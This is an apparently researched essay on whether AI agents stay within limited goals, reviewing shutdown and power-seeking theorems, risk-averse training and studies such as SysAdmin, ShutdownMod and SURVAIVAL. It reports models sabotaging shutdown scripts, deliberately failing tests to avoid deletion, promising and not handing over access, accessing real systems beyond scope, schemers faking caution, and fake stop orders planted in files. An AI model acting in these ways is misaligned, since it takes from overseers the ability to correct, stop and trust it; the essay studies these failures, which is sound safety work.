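### Restraint outside the training set

The best-known demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation come from simple games. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes CoinRun, in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agents still ran to the right. In another game, agents trained with twice as many chests as keys learned to value keys for their own sake. Given more keys than chests, they collected every key, even those they couldn't use. A limit could go wrong in the same way. If every resource an agent had to leave alone during training was money, "avoid money" and "avoid power" would earn the same reward.

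Thorstad points out that these were very simple systems and expects the range of mistakes to narrow as agents train in more varied settings. A modern language model can easily explain why hoarding keys is a bad idea. Evidence from 2026 only partly supports this expectation.

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, trained agents to copy either a teacher that worked safely or one that ignored safety. One agent flew a simulated quadcopter, and another, based on the language model Llama 3.2, handled customer records. Copying either teacher was about equally easy on tasks from training, but copying the safe one was considerably harder on new tasks. They also proved, for a simple control problem, that the right way to act can change much more sharply from task to task when the agent must also withstand disturbances. This makes it harder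 to work out safe behaviour for a new task from examples of old ones. They measured how far the agents strayed from their teachers, not how much harm they did, and the dangers were marked regions and disturbances, not chances to gain power. Still, the results give reason to doubt that an agent that learns a skill together with restraint will carry both equally well to new tasks.

Restraint can also weaken after training. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), language agents kept notes from routine clean-up jobs and later consulted them in situations with much higher stakes. The notes raised the rate of unsafe actions by one model, Sonnet 4.6, from below 1 per cent to between 66 and 81 per cent. When a user asked an agent to prioritise speed "here", only 32 of 575 notes tied the request to that task, and most turned it into a standing goal. None of this was power-seeking, but even capable language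 models can evidently drop the limits of an instruction when they write it down.

### Large changes and small ones

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) extend Turner and Tadepalli's counting argument to agents that have learned a goal in training. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In CoinRun, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level. The rewards of states that never came up in training did not affect what the agent did in training, so rearranging them in any reward function in the set gives another function in the set.

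Suppose the agent is in an unfamiliar state where it can shut down or carry on. As in the earlier theorem about shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent could keep returning to turns a goal that favours shutdown into one that favours carrying on. If there are n such states, avoiding shutdown is best for at least n/(n+1) of the goals, which is 90 per cent when n is nine.

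The proof requires a finite world, no negative rewards and a high discount factor. The agent must be unable to return to any state it encountered in training, and shutdown must not have occurred in training. In the model, the agent also receives the reward for shutdown only once, so with a discount factor of 0.99, shutting down for a reward of 1 is worth less than staying in a state that gives 0.02 at every step. These conditions exclude several designs meant to make shutdown attractive, such as negative rewards for staying on or practice at pressing a shutdown button.

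The most questionable assumption is that training picks a goal from the set at random. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents in one or two stages to find objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes. They then had each agent choose between 276 pairs of objects, including shapes and colours it had never seen. A simple ranking of the objects predicted the more frequent choice about 90 per cent of the time, so the agents had fairly coherent goals outside training. But those goals followed a pattern, in which shape mattered more than colour and goals from the first stage often survived the second. If the same holds for larger systems, the share of possible goals that favour avoiding shutdown may be a poor estimate of how often trained agents will avoid it.

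Tarsney similarly warns that theorems relying on substantial assumptions about goals give only limited support to instrumental convergence. Krakovna and Kramar make the narrower point, which is hard to dispute, that rewards in training don't determine what an agent will value in states that training never reached. Any restraint the agent shows in those states therefore depends on how the learning method generalises.

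*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) gives a more encouraging result for small changes. If every policy close enough to the best one in one world leads to shutdown within N steps on average, then in a sufficiently similar world, every policy about twice as close to the best one there leads to shutdown within N+1 steps on average. Two worlds are similar if each state in one has a counterpart in the other with nearly the same rewards and nearly the same chances of leading to corresponding states.

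The theorem requires that the new world contain no state that closely resembles shutdown but isn't shutdown. Otherwise an agent might "play dead". If it has a one-in-1,000 chance of waking at each step, it will lie still for about 1,000 steps on average and then resume its work. A world with such a state can be arbitrarily similar to the original, yet its best policies may never lead to a real shutdown.

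A second theorem covers systems with fixed behaviour, such as a language model after training, and doesn't require anyone to know their goals. It measures safety as the probability that the system eventually shuts down. The size of a change is the sum of all the changes in the probabilities of moving between states, plus a term for how far the system's internal representations of those states shift. For small enough changes and a single shutdown state, the loss of safety per unit of change is less than

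m × (1 + m)

where m is roughly how many steps the system usually runs before shutting down. When m is 10, the limit is 110, so keeping the loss below one percentage point requires a total change of less than about 0.00009. When m is 1,000, the change must be less than about 0.00000001.

Real deployment is unlikely to meet this standard. The sum runs over every state and action, and a language agent has an enormous number of both, so a new customer's files or one extra software tool could easily push it past the limit. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the permitted changes may be too small for any reasonable scheme to achieve. They add that a more capable model will be better at telling tests from real use, which will push its representations of the two further apart, though developers can measure this gap. Their definition of safety is also generous. It allows an agent to resist shutdown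 for a long time as long as it eventually shuts down, so a tiny random chance of shutdown at every step would make any agent count as safe. Most deployments probably involve changes too large for these guarantees but less complete than those Krakovna and Kramar assume.

### Is caution an easier target?

Some limits may be easier to train than others. In Forethought's proposal for risk-averse AI, Thornley and MacAskill argue that caution about resources is easy to reward correctly and that training is unlikely to fail to produce it.

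Trainers may be unable to tell whether a million lines of code follow their instructions, but they can calculate exactly which of two gambles a cautious agent should choose. With the utility function that Thornley and MacAskill recommend, they don't even need to know how much the agent owns or expects to earn. They could also add payments to any ordinary training task, so that the plan with the highest expected reward also has the highest expected utility. For rewards r from 0 up to but not including 1, one rule that does this is

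payment = −ln(1 − r)/α

With risk aversion α at 0.01, a reward of 0.5 corresponds to $69 and a reward of 0.9 to $230. Trainers might still reward cheating on the task by mistake. Thornley and MacAskill reply that an agent can cheat at its work and still be cautious with money, but they want developers to test whether training that encourages one undermines the other. Caps and deadlines are also fairly easy to build into a reward, but this does very little to help impact penalties, because impact on the world is not easy to build in.

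The target is broad partly because the agent's final goal can be wrong, as long as the agent pursues it cautiously. Many degrees of caution also work, though the number depends on how much the agent is paid. The table uses the earlier odds for payment, rebellion and stealing $10.

| Promised payment | Values of α at which the agent cooperates |
|---|---|
| $394 | 0.01 to 0.072 |
| $39,400 | 0.0001 to 0.072 |
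| $3.94 million | 0.000001 to 0.072 |

At the lowest payment, training must get α right to within a factor of about seven, while at the highest, the acceptable range spans a factor of about 70,000. Developers can therefore make up for imprecise training with higher wages, as long as the agent believes they will pay. A single test may not reveal which payment they need, since *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that four frontier models became more cautious as the stakes rose. Dhoot and colleagues trained caution into smaller models but leave open whether that caution is coherent enough for payment to secure an agent's cooperation.

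The harder case is a schemer, an agent that behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. Suppose a schemer that wants the whole universe can choose between a sure $40 and a coin flip for $100. The flip is worth $10 more to it on average. But if choosing the flip would lead its trainers to change its goal, and keeping that goal gives it even a one-in-a-billion chance of a prize worth more than $10 billion, it does better to take the $40. It then gives the same answers as a truly cautious agent and earns the same rewards, however accurately the trainers calculate them. Testing it on gambles of $100,000 doesn't help, because it has the same reason to pretend.

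Thornley and MacAskill accept that an ambitious schemer could get through the training and rebel after deployment. They hope to instil caution before an agent understands its situation and acquires long-term goals, but admit they can only speculate about the order in which it would learn these things. Caution seems quick to teach, since in one experiment they cite, 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. In Brown and Young's mazes, early goals persisted and could keep later ones from forming, which mildly supports the plan, but the same effect would protect ambition if ambition came first. Language models also learn a lot about AI training from their initial training text, so caution that developers add afterwards may come too late.

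Paying agents to reveal hidden goals wouldn't reliably expose a schemer. A misaligned agent that really is cautious has reason to take the money and confess. An ambitious one would give the same answer as an aligned agent with nothing to confess, so developers couldn't tell the two apart by their answers.

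## Do today's AI systems stay within limited goals?

Researchers can't distinguish a cautious agent from a schemer by its answers alone, but they can watch what agents do when a task gives them a chance to go too far. This evidence is indirect because most of the agents they watch are language models, which receive their goals in words. The instruction "make 100 paperclips" describes a capped objective, but reading it doesn't give a model a utility function that stops rising at 100. If the model keeps making paperclips, it has failed to act on the limit, which is little evidence about whether a capped objective would restrain an agent that had one. If the model stops at 100, it may have had no means of making more.

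The tests therefore provide evidence mostly about training. They show whether current methods produce systems that stay within a limit they can read, and what kinds of situations lead those systems to break it.

### Holding a quantity steady

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) describes the simplest test. A simulated agent eats potatoes to keep an internal level near a target, while random changes push the level up and down. The goal is homeostatic, so eating too much reduces the reward, as does eating too little. After each step, the model receives the new level and its reward, and answers with the number of potatoes to eat next. Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, ten times each for 100 steps.

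With one target, both models largely succeeded. With two independent targets, they often started well, then consumed far too much for one target and neglected the other. In one run, GPT-4o mini consumed 15 units at step 31, then 20, then 25. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units a step, and it finished almost 11,000 units above its target.

In another test, the model could harvest ten units per step and divide them between two goods. Each additional unit of a good was worth less than the last, so the best plan was to keep the two about equal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku did so for a few steps, then put everything into the first good and ended with 1,076 units of it and 154 of the other. A hint that balancing the goods was better improved the results considerably, but some runs still failed.

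The surplus lowered the model's reward and was useless for anything else, so this isn't instrumental convergence. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that confused models may fall back on maximising, or copy the pattern of their own recent answers. Copying fits the numbers well. The sequence 15, 20, 25 is easy for a text predictor to continue. In a run with the hint, GPT-4o mini moved one unit per step from an even split to ten units of one good, then stayed there.

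How often such runs occur is unclear. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain in their online post *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that averages would hide the failures, because they begin at different steps and can favour either goal. That is a good reason to look at single runs, but they could still have reported how many runs failed. Far more capable models have also replaced both models they tested.

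### Taking more than the task needs

Overeating in a simulation gives a model no power, but in *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) looked for power-seeking in a setting where power would help. They had seven models administer a Linux computer, with tasks such as configuring a login service or creating a user account. Extra access or resources could be useful in these tasks but were never necessary. Azarm and colleagues counted a model as seeking power when it acquired resources, evaded oversight or resisted termination beyond what the task required.

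Each model worked through ten tasks in a row, ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks across all models. In some conditions, models were told they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70 per cent of their tests, and in some they were told that reviewers would look for shortcuts. An AI judge flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers agreed about 40 of them, or 1.4 per cent of the total. After human review, the rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a model was told outright to seek power, the judge flagged every run, so it can at least detect obvious cases.

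Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for more than half of the confirmed cases, and some of its cases look like confusion. The model could see the names of later tasks and sometimes guessed what they involved and started on them unasked. The threat of termination didn't raise the overall rate. The judge flagged about 7 tasks in 700 with the threat alone and about 14 in 700 with neither the threat nor the warning.

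Power-seeking was more common on long tasks. The judge flagged 8.7 per cent of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0 per cent of those that took five or fewer. This fits the paperclip example, since extra resources help most when the chance of success without them is low. But the pattern was clear only in Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, and Gemini's confusion may also have grown as tasks went on.

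The overall rate of 1.4 per cent is low partly because of what Azarm and colleagues excluded. During some runs, they sent a security alert ordering the model to abandon its task, with a code that the original instructions had mentioned. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of these alerts as attempts to trick it, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 per cent of runs because it considered the order unverified. The researchers scored these refusals separately as resistance to a change of goal, although their definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination. They also told the judge to ignore unnecessary use of administrator rights where this was standard practice. The 1.4 per cent is therefore a cautious count of one kind of behaviour, mostly taking or changing things unnecessarily.

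### Stopping before the task is finished

Researchers had already argued for a year about the question that the refused alerts raise. In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish had models solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. Some tampered with the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish. *SURVIVAL*, a later study of self-preservation by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), notes that stronger instructions to allow the shutdown reduced the sabotage in most models but did not end it.

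Critics attribute the models' resistance to shutdown to unclear instructions. The models were told to solve the problems and to accept the shutdown, but not which took priority. The critics argue that a model has no drive to survive if it obeys once the instructions settle the priority. That seems right, but a model can resist shutdown without such a drive. Omohundro's chess robot resists because it can't play chess once it is switched off, and a model that disables a shutdown script to finish its maths is acting on the same reasoning. A clear instruction can outweigh that reasoning in the case it mentions. The real disagreement is over whether it also does so in cases that nobody thought to mention, and a test with one shutdown script can't settle that.

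*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-authored, measured how much of the resistance comes from doubt about who is giving the order. The researchers inserted an order to stop at various points in recordings of agents working on software tasks, then observed what a model did next. The model could check the order's digital signature before deciding what to do. Combining seven models, 150 tasks or recorded sessions, six wordings of the order and ten positions for it gave 63,000 tests.

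When models could check the stop order's signature, they failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4 per cent in recorded sessions with real developers. Biyani and colleagues also ran the first two sets without giving the models any way to check the order. In another test, they hid a fake stop order in files or query results that the model read while working, and the correct response was to carry on. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

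| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without signature check | Stopped for a fake order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

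Six of the seven models disobeyed the order much less often when they had a way to verify it, so ambiguity explains much of the non-compliance. Fable 5 carried on in 23 per cent of tests without the check but always stopped with it. The last column shows why some suspicion is healthy, since almost anyone who can edit a file can switch off the seemingly very obedient Gemini 3.1 Pro.

But ambiguity doesn't explain all the failures. In the developer sessions, 61 per cent of them came after the model had run a signature check that confirmed the order was genuine. When Kimi K3 was asked to stop because it had nearly used up its budget, it wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix" first. In 22 per cent of the failures on Terminal-Bench 2, the model's explanation gave priority to the task, and in 39 per cent it expressed doubts about the order. Many other failures came with no explanation.

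These tests can't detect an agent that keeps people from ordering a shutdown. For example, an agent that talked its operator out of ever ordering one would get a perfect score.

### The task or the agent's own fate

The SURVAIVAL study tries to distinguish an agent that fails to stop because it wants to finish a repair from one that fails to stop in order to survive. A simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself. For example, an agent in a hospital pharmacy finds a fault in its own dose checks and knows that it will be removed if it reports the fault. The researchers define self-preservation as behaviour that prevents, delays or reverses the agent's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. They have an AI judge rate the conversation and use fixed rules to check the record of the agent's actions.

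Across 15 models and 6,944 episodes, agents showed self-preservation 26.4 per cent of the time, and in 70 per cent of those cases the step the person needed never happened. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest, at 64 per cent. Zhang and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke this behaviour, so the rates are weak evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary use, and the comparisons between scenarios are more informative.

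In 12 of the scenarios, eight pressures push towards self-preservation. With all eight in place, agents blocked the necessary step in 24 per cent of episodes. They showed self-preservation while citing their own fate in 10 per cent of episodes, and while citing the task in 12 per cent. The researchers then relaxed one pressure at a time, and the table gives the resulting changes in percentage points.

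| What the researchers changed | Blocked the step | Cited own fate | Cited the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent faces restriction, not permanent deletion | −12 | −7 | 0 |
| The work will get done without the agent | −8 | 0 | −6 |
| The step happens unless the agent interferes | −8 | +9 | −3 |
| The person directs the agent's first checks | −7 | 0 | −6 |
| The person puts people at risk first | −7 | +1 | −6 |
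| The scenario exaggerates the consequences | −6 | −1 | −4 |
| A better successor is available | −5 | −1 | −3 |
| An outside reviewer will see the full record | −4 | 0 | −3 |

The last two changes had no statistically significant effect on blocking. The first two rows are the most useful for the argument about limited goals. Giving the agent a milder fate sharply reduced the cases in which it cited that fate, but didn't change those in which it cited its task. Assuring the agent that the work would get done reduced the task cases and left the fate cases unchanged. Instrumental reasoning predicts this second result, because an agent that resists only for the sake of its task has no reason to resist once somebody else will do the task.

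Stated reasons can be false, so Zhang and colleagues also compared scenarios that differ only in who or what would be harmed. Agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24 per cent of episodes when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5 per cent when it would change nothing. This looks like self-protection, but agents also protected other things. A coding agent told to delete its memory resisted in 10 per cent of episodes normally and in 54 per cent when the memory held a free clinic's only copy of its notes. When a cost-cutting rule would remove a service, agents protected an ordinary software tool at least as often as themselves.

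Agents showed self-preservation most often when they had to decide whether to give up access or computing power, at 69 per cent of episodes, while accepting shutdown was near the middle. SysAdmin found that models seldom take resources they don't need. Both results may be right, since an agent can keep what it has by doing nothing. In 35 per cent of the self-preservation cases, the agent promised to take a step, such as handing over its access, and never took it. Among agents that resisted, 82 per cent blocked the step when they had to carry it out themselves, but fewer than half did when it was going to happen anyway, so an off-switch that needs the agent's cooperation is a poor one.

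### Four incidents outside the simulation

All these studies use invented scenarios, and models often notice this. Accidents in 2026 provide a different kind of evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems while taking cybersecurity tests, which are bounded tasks with a clear end. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the open internet.

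Anthropic found three of the incidents in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth after discovering that the scan had missed some. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Neither total gives a useful failure rate, because in most of those transcripts the model probably had no real system to break into and no reason to try. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public versions, as is usual in such tests.

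The models had been told that everything within reach was part of the exercise, so they arguably broke no rule they knew of, but Anthropic doesn't accept this as a full excuse. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task as alignment problems, in addition to the security failure. It also mentions a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access for a test. That case can't be blamed on a false description of the network. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents independently, with access to staff and further transcripts.

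None of the four tasks rewarded power for its own sake or required much of it. The models went out of bounds because using a real system looked like a way to finish a small task.

### Limits in writing

Developers write the limits in ordinary language and train these models to follow them, rather than building in a capped utility function or an impact penalty. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, the model should not seek power in unauthorised ways or undermine people's ability to correct it or shut it down. The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec restricts the model to goals that its instructions imply, and rules out self-preservation and the accumulation of resources as the model's own aims. The model should also stay within an agreed scope, and limit and report side effects.

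These rules cover much the same ground as the formal proposals. A ban on accumulating resources corresponds to a power penalty, and a rule about side effects corresponds to an impact penalty. Ordinary language can handle cases that a formula can't, such as the difference between repairing a worn part and expanding a factory. But it has no equivalent of λ, the weight that sets how much task performance a model should give up to avoid a given side effect. Training has to settle that tradeoff, and nobody can learn the result by reading the document.

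None of the studies above tests compliance with either document rule by rule, but they suggest that models usually follow the rule against needless acquisition in routine work. Models seem to follow rules about accepting correction less reliably when they doubt the order or would lose something by obeying. Compliance also varies so much between models, even those from the same developer, that one model's results are a poor guide to another's. Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates of self-preservation in SURVAIVAL and Claude Haiku 5.5 had one of the highest, although in 43 per cent of Haiku's cases the model handed the decision back to the person, which is little cause for concern.

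### Why models overstep

Task fixation has the best support among the competing explanations. It accounts for the models that verified a stop order and kept working, and for the effect of assuring an agent that its work would get done. It also fits Anthropic's diagnosis of the incidents. *ManagerBench* (2025) adds evidence that models put a goal ahead of harm they can recognise. Many models in that study chose harmful actions to meet an operational goal, even though their ratings of the harm broadly matched people's.

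Role-play is harder to rule out as an explanation. In their private reasoning, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B identified the SURVAIVAL scenarios as probable tests in 95 and 98 per cent of episodes respectively, and Qwen's reasoning often reads as if it were playing an assigned part. But telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered the rate of self-preservation only from 68 to 60 per cent. Role-play can also still do harm, since the models in the Anthropic incidents caused real damage after being told they were in a simulation.

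Learned maximising, the idea that training leaves models with a general habit of pursuing more, would be the most worrying explanation for anyone who hopes to use capped goals. The evidence for it is thin and comes mainly from BioBlue's two small models, whose runaway answers look at least as much like copied patterns as like maximising.

If task fixation is the main cause, capping the task helps little, because an agent interrupted halfway has not yet reached the cap. Fixing one bug is a very limited goal, but an agent that has nearly fixed it still has a reason to delay a shutdown. These agents lack a limit on how far they will go to finish, which impact penalties and rules of priority are meant to provide.
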